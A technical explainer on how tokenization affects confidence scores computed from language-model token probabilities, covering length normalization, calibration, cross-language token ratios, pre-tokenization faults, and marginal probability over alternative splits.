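# How tokenization distorts confidence scores computed from a language model's probabilities

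## How a language model's confidence is computed from tokens

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, characters or single bytes. At every step, the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Because the model already computes these probabilities to generate text, engineers often combine them into a confidence score, a number that should reflect how likely the model's answer is to be right.

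The score also depends on how the answer is split by the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer may keep one name whole and split another into six tokens. The average number of tokens per word, called the tokenizer's fertility, is higher in some languages than in others. Each extra token adds another probability to the calculation, so two answers that are equally likely to be right can get different scores because one was split into more tokens.

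### Where tokens come from

Early neural translation systems used a list of whole words, typically 30,000 to 50,000, and looked up any other word in a dictionary. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, replaced the word list with smaller units, which they found by adapting byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994. The procedure starts with single characters and counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text. It joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, then counts again, repeating until it reaches the number of merges the designer has chosen. The final vocabulary holds the starting characters plus one new symbol per merge. Many large models still use a version of this method, including GPT-4, whose vocabulary has about 100,000 entries. Some tokenizers start from the bytes of UTF-8, the standard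 encoding for text in all scripts, so that they can represent any text.

Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with four training words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges join "r" to the end-of-word mark, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the final "r". With those merges, the tokenizer splits "lower", which was not a training word, into "low" and "er", but splits the training word "wider" into "w", "i", "d" and "er". Both words have five letters, but "lower" takes two tokens and "wider" takes four, because "low" and the final "er" each occur in two of the training words and "wid" occurs in only one.

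The number of tokens in a word reflects how common its string of letters was in the text used to build the tokenizer, not how hard the word or the question is. Some kinds of words are also more likely to be split than others. Among 100 rare words in their German data, Sennrich and colleagues counted 56 compounds and 21 names. They also warned that separate tokenizers for two languages may split the same name differently.

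### From token probabilities to a score

For each position in the answer, the network computes one number per vocabulary entry, its logit $z_k$. A function called the softmax turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, and appends it to the text. The network then computes a fresh distribution for the next position, which takes into account everything written so far. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, give the probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$ as the product of these steps:

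$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

This is the sequence probability. No factor can exceed 1, so an additional token can lower the product or leave it alone but never raise it. In practice people work with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which turns the product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

A higher NLL means a less likely answer. The sum tends to grow with the number of tokens, $L$, so it is usually divided by $L$ to give a length-normalized score. Two other common forms of this score are perplexity, $\exp(\mathrm{NLL}/L)$, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $\exp(-\mathrm{NLL}/L)$. They are reciprocals, so a perplexity of 1.25 is equivalent to a geometric mean of 0.80. Malinin and Gales divide by length because a distribution over long sequences can have more entropy (more spread) than one over short sequences,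 and a rate per token makes the two comparable.

All of these scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big( -\sum_k p_{l,k} \log p_{l,k} \Big)$$

If the token in a one-token sequence has probability 0.8 and one other token has the remaining 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 (using natural logarithms). If the 0.2 is instead spread evenly over twenty other tokens, the entropy rises to 1.10, but the sequence probability is still 0.8.

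Papers use these names differently. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty measures, "sequence probability" means the NLL, and "perplexity" means the average NLL per token. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, use 1 minus the sequence probability. These two forms of sequence probability rank answers in the same order, but a threshold tuned on one can't be used on the other. The tokens included also vary. Perplexity often covers the prompt as well as the answer, but *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) restricts it to the answer because prompts themselves differ in how likely they are.

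Computing these scores requires access to the token probabilities, which some providers withhold. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for GPT-5 series models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Users of such models have to rely on methods that need only the generated text.

### One answer under three sets of probabilities

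Suppose a model answers a question with one token, to which it assigned probability 0.8. If a different tokenizer splits the same answer into four tokens, the first might be uncertain and the rest nearly certain, or all four might be uncertain.

| Token probabilities | Product | NLL | Geometric mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.8, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
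| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

One would expect a pattern like 0.8, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 from a long name, because the first token largely determines the rest. The product stays close to 0.8, which seems right, since the model made only one real choice. The geometric mean rises to 0.94 because it averages that uncertain choice with three nearly certain ones. Mean token entropy has the same weakness. If the remaining probability at each position belongs to a single alternative token, the mean entropy falls from 0.50 for the one-token answer to 0.17 for the four-token one.

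With a probability of 0.8 at each of four positions, the geometric mean is 0.80, but the product is 0.41, which looks suspect. Which figure is more accurate depends on what other strings make up the remaining 0.59. If they are wrong answers, 0.41 is fair and the geometric mean is overconfident. But they may be other ways of giving the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. It might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of one meaning is split among several strings. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the general point that token probabilities mix the choice of wording with doubt about the meaning.

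Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Model Cascades* that a long product is also less reliable because each token probability is an imperfect estimate, and the errors compound as the sequence grows. In their experiments, summing the log-probabilities penalized long answers regardless of quality, and averaging tended to over-correct and penalize short ones.

Summing fails when an answer contains many small uncertainties that have little to do with whether it is right, and averaging fails when one real uncertainty is surrounded by nearly certain tokens. Neither method works in both cases, because the right choice depends on where in the answer the uncertainty lies. Scoring an answer by its least probable token gives 0.80 in every row of the table. This keeps the uncertainty about the name from being averaged away, but it would also give 0.80 to an answer with four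 separate, real uncertainties. Gupta and colleagues tried the minimum and other quantiles of the token probabilities, and no single quantile worked well on all their datasets.

### What the scores are used for

The simplest use of a confidence score is to flag answers that are probably wrong. A system can also accept an answer only if its confidence meets a threshold, and otherwise hand the case to a person or another model. Vashurin and colleagues describe handing cases to a human operator, which matters most where errors have serious consequences, as in health care. The systems that Gupta and colleagues studied hand them to a larger and more expensive model.

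*GLiDE* (2026), which presents a model for making such decisions, distinguishes this kind of deferral from a model answering "I don't know". A model learns to give that answer in training, while deferral is a rule that the operator applies afterwards, with any threshold they choose. A system can use both. *READY or Not* (2026), on the use of AI agents in companies, treats human review as part of the system under evaluation, so it counts the cost of review along with the model's errors.

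Tokenization causes practical problems when a system compares confidence scores with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 on the product, the first two rows of the table go out automatically and the third goes to a person. With a threshold of 0.9 on the geometric mean, only the second row goes out automatically.

### How to judge a score

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match the share of answers that are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard example of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. They measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and another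 holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are correct. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

According to Nakkiran and colleagues, language models that have only been pretrained are typically well calibrated on the next token. This helps when the answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test, but it does not directly give a calibrated confidence in an answer of several tokens.

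AUROC measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, and guessing scores 0.5. If two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four confidences would change the calibration but not the AUROC, so a good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

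In a system with a confidence threshold, coverage is the share of requests that clear the threshold and so don't need a person to handle them. Selective error is the error rate among those requests. If 800 of 1,000 requests clear the threshold and 40 of those 800 are wrong, coverage is 80% and selective error is 5%. Raising the threshold normally lowers both if the score is good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) reduced an image classifier's error from about 6.5% to below 1% by rejecting the least confident cases, which left coverage at about 79%.

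Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, shows how much the choice between summing and averaging can matter. Phalod had five open models answer multiple-choice questions and turned the scores of the options into a confidence. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions, the summed score reached an AUROC of 0.753, while the averaged score reached 0.555, little better than guessing. At 80% coverage, the selective error was 23.5% with summing and 36.9% with averaging. With averaging, the model was wrong on 39.8% of all questions, so setting aside the least confident fifth lowered the error by only 2.9 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, averaging had the higher AUROC, at 0.614 against 0.578. Each method's scores also determined which answers the model gave, so part of the difference in error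 comes from the answers themselves.

A confound misleads comparisons of confidence scores by changing either the score alone or both the score and the correctness it should predict. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of two languages, but its answers take one token at probability 0.8 in the first and four tokens at 0.8 each in the second. The product of the token probabilities is 0.80 in the first language and 0.41 in the second, and the gap comes entirely from the token count. A confound that changes both the score and correctness is harder to notice. Suppose half of a model's answers are short, and 10% of those are wrong, while the other half are long, and 40% of those are wrong. A score that only ranked short answers above long ones would reach an AUROC of 0.70, with ties counted as half a win.

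## Measuring how unevenly a tokenizer splits different languages and domains

Correcting a confidence score for token counts first requires knowing how much the counts differ. Measuring this doesn't require running the language model, because the tokenizer is a separate program that splits a given text the same way every time. A laptop is enough, given a suitable set of texts and a careful choice of what to divide the token counts by.

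### Counting tokens in parallel text

The texts should be parallel, meaning that every language has a translation of the same sentences. With unrelated texts, a difference in token counts could come from the subject matter instead of the language. Many studies use FLORES-200, about 2,000 sentences that professional translators put into some 200 languages. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 African languages with a procedure that works for others too:

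1. Convert all text to the same Unicode form, because Unicode has two ways of storing many accented letters.
2. Count the tokens, words, characters and bytes in each sentence, leaving out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.
3. Add up each count over the whole collection, and only then divide.
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the sentences to get a confidence interval.

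Dividing total tokens by total words gives the fertility. The token ratio compares a language $L$ with English on the same sentences:

$$R_L = \frac{\sum_i T(x_i^{L})}{\sum_i T(x_i^{\mathrm{en}})}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. A ratio of 2 means the same content takes twice as many tokens as in English. Many papers call this ratio the "premium".

The way the ratio is calculated in step 3 affects the result. Suppose two English sentences have 5 and 50 tokens and their translations have 15 and 60. Dividing the totals gives 75/55, or 1.36, but averaging the two sentence ratios (3 and 1.2) gives 2.1. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) averages the sentence ratios, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Somide's. The ratio of totals is more stable, but it gives short sentences little weight, which is a drawback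 if the monitored system mostly gives short answers.

Somide defines "premium" differently, as fertility in one language divided by fertility in English. This equals the token ratio only if both languages use the same number of words. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 tokenizer, Somide reports premiums of 2.26 for Zulu and 1.85 for Yoruba. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, compared total tokens on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found the opposite order, with Zulu at 1.62 and Yoruba at 3.14. The texts differ, but word length probably explains much of the reversal, since Zulu uses one long word where Yoruba uses several short ones. Total tokens are the better measure for confidence scores because the NLL adds up over tokens, not words.

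The ratio can also mislead because its denominator is the tokenizer's own English count. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured nine tokenizers on the languages of India. Sarvam-1, which was built for those languages, has a Marathi ratio of 1.07, close to parity. But it needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's tokenizer does, and dividing by GPT-4o's English count raises the Marathi ratio to 1.25. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found that recent Claude models have a French ratio of 1.45, the median of seven tokenizers, but use about 122,000 tokens for the French test text, compared with 71,000 for Mistral's Tekken tokenizer. An operator who switches models therefore has to measure token counts again, even if the ratios look alike.

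A tokenizer that doesn't cover a script may replace long stretches of text with a single "unknown" token, which makes the count misleadingly low. Câmara found that Tucano, a tokenizer built from Portuguese, did this to as much as half of the text in non-Latin scripts. Turning the tokens back into text and comparing it with the original exposes the problem. If a tokenizer is available only through a provider's counting service, the count includes hidden formatting. To correct for this, Serval subtracted seven tokens per message for Claude, after subtracting eight in an earlier draft. An error of one token hardly matters in a long document, but it is large for a two-token answer. The choice of translation also affects the result, since two Brazilian Portuguese versions of the Declaration gave Câmara ratios of 1.22 and 1.15 under the same tokenizer.

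Average fertility should be reported with its spread. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) ran six tokenizers on parallel text in 25 languages. Their fertility was nearly the same in English, from 1.21 to 1.25, but in Greek it ranged from 2.29 with Llama 4 Maverick to 5.73 with Qwen3, a factor of 2.5. In Ukrainian it ranged from 2.16 to 3.62.

A monitor scores answers one at a time, so the spread of token counts within a language matters as well as the average. In a language with an average ratio of 1.4, some one-word answers may still take one token and others seven. The best sample is a set of correct answers from the system's own work, translated into each language. The results should include the median, minimum and maximum token count for each language.

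### Languages without spaces between words

Computing fertility requires counting words, usually by counting the strings between spaces. Chinese, Japanese, Burmese, Khmer and Lao don't put spaces between words, and Thai puts them between phrases. Splitting Thai at its spaces would count a whole phrase as one word, giving a very high fertility that reflects the lack of spaces between words rather than the tokenizer. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) leaves fertility undefined for these languages and reports tokens per 100 characters.

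*Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compares seven tokenizers on 100 natural and 20 programming languages. When it counts tokens per unit of text, the unit depends on the script. It is a word in English, a single character in Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, and a syllable in Tibetan, which puts a mark between syllables. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 uses 0.37 tokens per Thai character, and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss uses 1.3 per English word. These two numbers can't be compared, because a Thai character is only a small part of a word. Gubler warns that such figures are useful for comparing tokenizers on one language, but not for comparing languages.

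The token ratio avoids the problem because it doesn't involve words. For simplified Chinese, Serval found ratios from 0.95 with DeepSeek's tokenizer to 1.40 with Tekken. Chinese therefore takes slightly fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek's tokenizer.

### Bytes per character

When a tokenizer that starts from UTF-8 bytes has learned no merges for a piece of text, it splits the text into single bytes, so each character takes as many tokens as it has bytes. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) calls this worst-case token count the encoding floor.

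| Characters | Bytes per character in UTF-8 |
|---|---|
| Unaccented Latin letters, the digits 0 to 9 | 1 |
| Most Cyrillic, Arabic and Hebrew letters | 2 |
| Devanagari (used for Hindi and Nepali), Thai, Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 3 |
| Many emoji and some rare characters | 4 |

Merges reduce common text to far fewer tokens than bytes, but text in rare scripts stays close to one token per byte. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar. The word consists of a consonant and three marks, which take up 12 bytes. GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into nine tokens, while the English "you" is one.

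A text's length in bytes depends on how many characters it has as well as how many bytes each character takes. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text takes over four times as many bytes in Burmese or Tibetan as in Chinese. All three scripts use three bytes per character, but Chinese needs far fewer characters.

Because of these differences, bytes per token is a poor way to compare languages. In the data of Regmi and colleagues, GPT-4o's tokenizer averages 7.84 bytes per token in Nepali and 4.95 in English, which makes it look more efficient in Nepali. But it uses 2.32 tokens per Nepali word and only 1.23 per English word. The Nepali tokens contain more bytes mainly because each Nepali character does. (Bits per byte, a unit for scoring answers, inherits the same problem.)

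### From 2023 to current tokenizers

Petrov and colleagues compared 17 tokenizers in 2023 and found that GPT-4's used 15 times as many tokens for Shan as for English. With GPT-2's older tokenizer, the ratio was almost 19. Even Portuguese, one of the languages that needed the fewest tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, took about 50% more than English.

Vocabularies have grown since then. The one that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share has about 200,000 entries, twice as many as GPT-4's. Arimbur and colleagues found the following token ratios to English:

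| Language (script) | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Nemo | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Tamil (Tamil) | 7.63 | 3.07 | 2.18 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.58 | 12.93 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 6.44 | 12.45 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the ratio for Hindi fell by two thirds, while the ratio for Santali rose slightly. Sarvam-30B, which an Indian company built for Indian languages, has a ratio of 2.5 or below on all 25 language-and-script pairs in the study. This suggests that the high ratios come from how designers allocate the vocabulary rather than from the languages themselves. The row for Mizo shows that a language written in the Latin script can still fall short of parity.

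Other recent measurements are similar. On translated news in 124 language varieties, Serval found median ratios between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. French took 31% to 58% more tokens than English, while Khmer took from 2.4 times as many as English with Gemma 3 to 14.3 times as many with Tekken. Somide found that Amharic's fertility was 7.36 times that of English on GPT-5's tokenizer but 2.47 times on Gemma 4's. The figure for West Africa's N'Ko script was almost 9 on most tokenizers and 6 on the best, Qwen 3's. For the largest languages, the gap has shrunk to well under a factor of two on the better tokenizers, but for some scripts it is about as wide as it was in 2023.

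The ratio also depends on which script users type in. Many people in India write their languages in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues compared the Latin and native-script versions of text that native speakers had romanized. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version took between a quarter and about half as many tokens as the native script. With GPT-4o's, the two took about the same number for most languages, and with Sarvam-30B's, the Latin version usually took more. A monitor that groups its scores by language alone would mix these cases, so it should also record the script.

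### One faulty rule in the tokenizer

Most tokenizers first cut text into word-like pieces with a fixed rule, a step called pre-tokenization, and then apply merges only within each piece. The tokenizer for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, treats a word as an unbroken run of characters that Unicode classifies as letters, and many later tokenizers reuse this definition.

GPT-2's splitting rule treats a word as a run of letters. This works for English but not for Nepali, which writes most vowels as marks attached to a consonant. Unicode doesn't count these marks as letters, so the rule separates each one from its consonant. It cuts *nepālī*, the Nepali word for "Nepali", into six pieces: three consonants and three vowel marks. Merges can't cross these cuts, so a word needs at least as many tokens as it has pieces, whatever the vocabulary size or training text. Regmi and colleagues calculated this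 minimum for Nepali as 4.67 tokens per word. Treating the marks as letters lowers it to 1.14.

They then trained two tokenizers that differed only in this class of characters. Both had a vocabulary of 65,536 entries and learned from the same 2,000 megabytes of text, half of it Nepali. The letters-only tokenizer used 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the corrected one used 1.58. The corrected tokenizer used 2.1% more tokens per English word, because Nepali words took up some of the vocabulary that English had used. In the same experiment on Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Malayalam, the correction reduced tokens per word by factors of 2.5 to 3.9.

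Regmi and colleagues first assumed that their tokenizer needed more Nepali text. To test this, they raised the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95%. Fertility varied by only 1.7% under the faulty rule, but by 33.9% under the corrected one. Collecting more data would therefore have helped little under the faulty rule, though high fertility in a language with little text online is easy to mistake for a sign of too little data.

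The letters-only rule is still common. Among 1,345 of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, 63.3% used it, and these accounted for 72.5% of downloads. The rule doesn't harm a model used only in English, so these figures don't measure how many models it harms. It is also less severe in a common variant that lets a mark join the letter after it, which splits *nepālī* into four pieces instead of six. Llama 3 uses this variant and needs 3.76 tokens per Nepali word. Correcting the rule makes low fertility possible but doesn't guarantee it. DeepSeek-V3 has a corrected rule and still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, because its vocabulary contains few Nepali strings.

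### Measuring domains as well as languages

A tokenizer that splits news efficiently may not split contracts or prescriptions as efficiently. Ovcharov compared legal, news and encyclopedic text in Ukrainian and concluded that tokenizers rank similarly on all three, with a rank correlation above 0.97. The six tokenizers tested on both news and encyclopedic text ranked in the same order on each. The evidence for legal text is weaker, because among the six models with both legal and news figures, Amazon's Nova Pro drops from third most efficient on legal text to fifth on news. The rank correlation for those six works out to about 0.83.

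A stable ranking helps someone choose a model, but confidence scores depend on the number of tokens, which varied by domain. GPT-4o's tokenizer used 2.45 tokens per word on Ukrainian news and 2.83 on Wikipedia, which has more names and technical terms. Individual terms can take far more tokens than the average word. Ovcharov tested 12 Ukrainian legal terms, and Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer used an average of 3.5 tokens per term, compared with 2.43 per word across legal text. Qwen3's tokenizer used 6.6, compared with 3.90.

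Legal citations take many tokens even in English, because they mix abbreviations, punctuation and numbers. A common pre-tokenization rule, which cuts numbers into groups of up to three digits, divides "42 U.S.C. § 1983", the US law on civil rights suits, into nine pieces. The citation therefore takes at least nine tokens, though a reader would count it as four words. Ordinary English prose averages about 1.2 tokens per word.

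How a tokenizer splits a number depends almost entirely on its rule for dividing text before merging. Among the common rules Regmi and colleagues list, one makes each digit a separate piece, another groups digits in threes, and GPT-2's keeps the whole number together, so the merges determine how it is split. A nine-digit invoice number takes nine tokens under the first rule and as few as three under the second.

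Gubler found that the tokenizers of Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss are almost equally efficient on programming languages but differ widely on natural ones. Code narrows the gap between natural languages when it appears alongside prose, because the code is the same whichever language the prose is in. If an explanation takes 100 tokens in English and 300 in another language, adding 100 tokens of code to both lowers the ratio from 3 to 2. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, audited programming lessons that mix code, English error names and explanations. According to Câmara, they found a ratio of 2.37 for Yoruba on GPT-4o's tokenizer, well below Câmara's 3.14 on legal prose without code.

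Ovcharov didn't test biomedical text, so a medical system needs its own token counts for drug names. Many drug names are invented words that are rare in ordinary text, so a tokenizer probably has few merges for them. A fair test puts each name in the middle of a sentence, since tokenizers often treat a word differently after a space, and compares its token count with those of ordinary nouns of the same length. How familiar a word looks is an unreliable guide to how many tokens it takes. Petrov and colleagues note that GPT-2 has a single token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably from the software of an online shop, but uses three for the common Japanese character meaning "to say".

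### Repairs that need a new model

Designers of a new tokenizer can narrow these gaps considerably. They can correct the pre-tokenization rule, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Changing the mix of training text also helps, unless the rule prevents it. Serval trained small tokenizers on French and English and found that raising the French share from zero to 25% cut the French ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising the share further helped French only slightly and hurt English more.

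Another approach is to change the underlying character encoding. Kim and Jung keep UTF-8 for characters of one or two bytes and use UTF-16 for the rest, so that most three-byte characters take only two bytes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, this reduced Santali from 341 to 223 tokens per sentence and left English almost unchanged at 31. Using UTF-16 for all characters made the ratios between languages even more uniform, but partly by raising English to 41 tokens per sentence. The gains from the mixed encoding are largest for rare scripts and shrink as the vocabulary grows.

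Byte-level models read single bytes instead of tokens from a learned vocabulary. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Byte Language Models* that such models predict text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but worse when both are trained with the same amount of computation. Byte-level models still split languages unevenly, because a Hindi letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. Wang and colleagues also found that many bytes are almost certain and that uncertainty is concentrated near the boundaries of word-like units. Averaging over all the bytes of an answer would therefore still dilute its few uncertain choices, as it does for a long name split into many tokens.

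Someone monitoring an existing model can't do any of this. During training, the model learned a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it assigns probabilities only to those tokens, so it can't use a tokenizer with different ones. Kim and Jung say that their encoding can't simply be added to trained models, and Serval notes that a new tokenizer requires retraining at least the token vectors. Adding tokens to an existing vocabulary also requires training and may not achieve much. In Serval, adding 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer only lowered the French ratio from 1.56 to 1.43. An operator can choose a model whose tokenizer suits the languages and domains in use. Otherwise, the token counts are fixed, and any correction has to be made to the score.

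## Computing the probability of a text rather than of one way of splitting it

In theory, the probability of the text itself needs no correction for token counts. Suppose a name has probability 0.8 of coming next in an answer, and one tokenizer keeps it whole while another splits it in two. A perfect model with the first tokenizer gives the single token 0.8. With the second tokenizer, the first half of the name might get 0.85, because other names begin with the same letters. The second half would then get 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94. The product is 0.8 again because of the chain rule of probability, which holds for any number of tokens.

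In a perfect model, only the product of the token probabilities stays the same however the text is split. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens gives the geometric mean, which depends on the split. For token probabilities of 0.85 and 0.94, the product is 0.80 but the geometric mean is 0.89.

If two trained models differ only in their tokenizers and give the same text different probabilities, at least one of the probabilities is wrong. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, call this effect tokenization bias and prove that it is zero in a perfect model and large in an untrained one. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, so with 32,000 entries each token adds log 32,000, or 10.4 nats, to the NLL. (A nat is the unit of NLL when the logarithms are natural, and one nat is a factor of 2.7 in probability.)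 Before training, splitting a word into two tokens instead of keeping it as one therefore adds 10.4 nats to its NLL. Training removes some of this penalty.

### Measuring the penalty for a split

Comparing words the tokenizer keeps whole with words it splits would be misleading, because tokenizers keep common words whole and models predict common words better anyway. Comparing two splits of the same word within a single model doesn't work either, because the model saw only one of them in training. Training a separate model for every possible vocabulary would take too much compute.

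Lesci and colleagues found a natural experiment in how byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary. The merge order ranks candidate tokens, and the vocabulary ends at an arbitrary cutoff, such as 32,000. The 32,000th candidate gets its own token, while the 32,001st stays split, usually in two. The two candidates are about equally common, so any sudden difference in how well the model predicts them should come from the split. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

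The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the vocabulary-building procedure past the cutoff, to find out which strings it would have added next.
2. For each string, average the log-probability that the model gives to its characters over all the places where it occurs in held-out text.
3. Take the strings ranked near the cutoff and fit a line with a jump in it:

$$Y_k = f(k) + \psi \cdot \mathbb{1}[k \le K]$$

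Here $Y_k$ is the average log-probability of the string ranked $k$, $K$ is the cutoff, $f$ is a straight line, and the last factor is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others. The jump $\psi$ is the effect of a string having its own token. The method assumes that, without the cutoff, the average would change smoothly with rank. The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 strings but settled with at least 1,000 on each side of the cutoff. Replacing the line with more flexible curves gave similar results.

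The first step requires details that developers rarely publish, so Lesci and colleagues trained their own models. In a model with 57 million parameters (not counting its token vectors) and a vocabulary of 32,000, strings at the cutoff had an average log-probability of -7.72 if they were in the vocabulary and -10.60 if they weren't. Splitting a string therefore lowered its log-probability by 2.88 nats, which cut its probability by a factor of about 17. The difference was similar, at 2.51 nats, with WordPiece, another common way of building a vocabulary. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000, perhaps because strings near that cutoff are more common and so appear more often in training.

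Larger models had a smaller penalty. At 850 million parameters it was about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7, only slightly less than at 340 million. More training didn't remove it either. In the 57-million-parameter model, the penalty fell sharply over the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps and then slowly grew as the model's predictions improved, whereas one would expect it to keep shrinking in a model that was approaching perfection.

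It isn't clear that confident answers lose as much as 1 nat, which would lower a probability of 0.8 to 0.29, enough to fail most thresholds. A log-probability of -7.72 is a probability of about 0.0004, so the average is mostly over places where the model didn't expect the string. The models were also small and trained on English, and the method measures the effect only near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the bias may lower probabilities in languages whose words take more tokens, but they didn't test this. These results therefore don't justify adding back 1 nat to a score for each extra token.

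### Adding up the splits of a text

A second problem arises within a single model. The tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, which is its canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary usually allows many other splits. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the model gives each of these splits some probability too. The marginal probability of a text $c$ is the sum over all of them:

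$$P(c) = \sum_{v \,:\, \mathrm{text}(v) = c} P(v)$$

Suppose that a toy vocabulary contains "t", "e", "a", "te" and "tea". It allows three splits of the word "tea", to which a model might give these invented probabilities:

| Split | Token probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| tea (canonical) | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| te + a | 0.02, 0.50 | 0.010 |
| t + e + a | 0.01, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.002 |

The marginal probability is 0.612, and the usual method would give 0.600. With real vocabularies, the number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 splits of the word "Tokens" under the tokenizer of Llama 2, and more than 10<sup>267</sup> splits of their paper's abstract.

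There is no general shortcut for the sum, because the probability of each token depends on the exact tokens before it. For example, "a" has a different probability after the token "te" than after the tokens "t" and "e". Geh and colleagues proved that computing the marginal probability is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof turns a logical formula into a string that repeats "abc". Each "abc" can be split only into "a" and "bc" or into "ab" and "c", which stand for true and false, so every split of the string assigns true or false to the formula's variables. Even deciding whether any split has a probability above a given value is NP-complete. These results concern the worst case for long strings, and a computer can still list every split of a short word.

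For longer texts, researchers estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw $K$ splits at random from a distribution $Q$ that is easy to sample from, divide the model's probability for each by its chance of being drawn, and average the results:

$$P(c) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{P(v_k)}{Q(v_k)}$$

Suppose $Q$ draws the three splits of "tea" with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Each draw of the whole word contributes 0.60/0.90 = 0.667, and each draw of "te" and "a" contributes 0.01/0.08 = 0.125. Nine draws of the whole word and one of "te" and "a" average 0.6125, close to the true 0.612. The estimate is right on average for any $Q$ that can draw every split. But if $Q$ rarely draws a split that holds much of the probability, most estimates will be too low and a few far too high.

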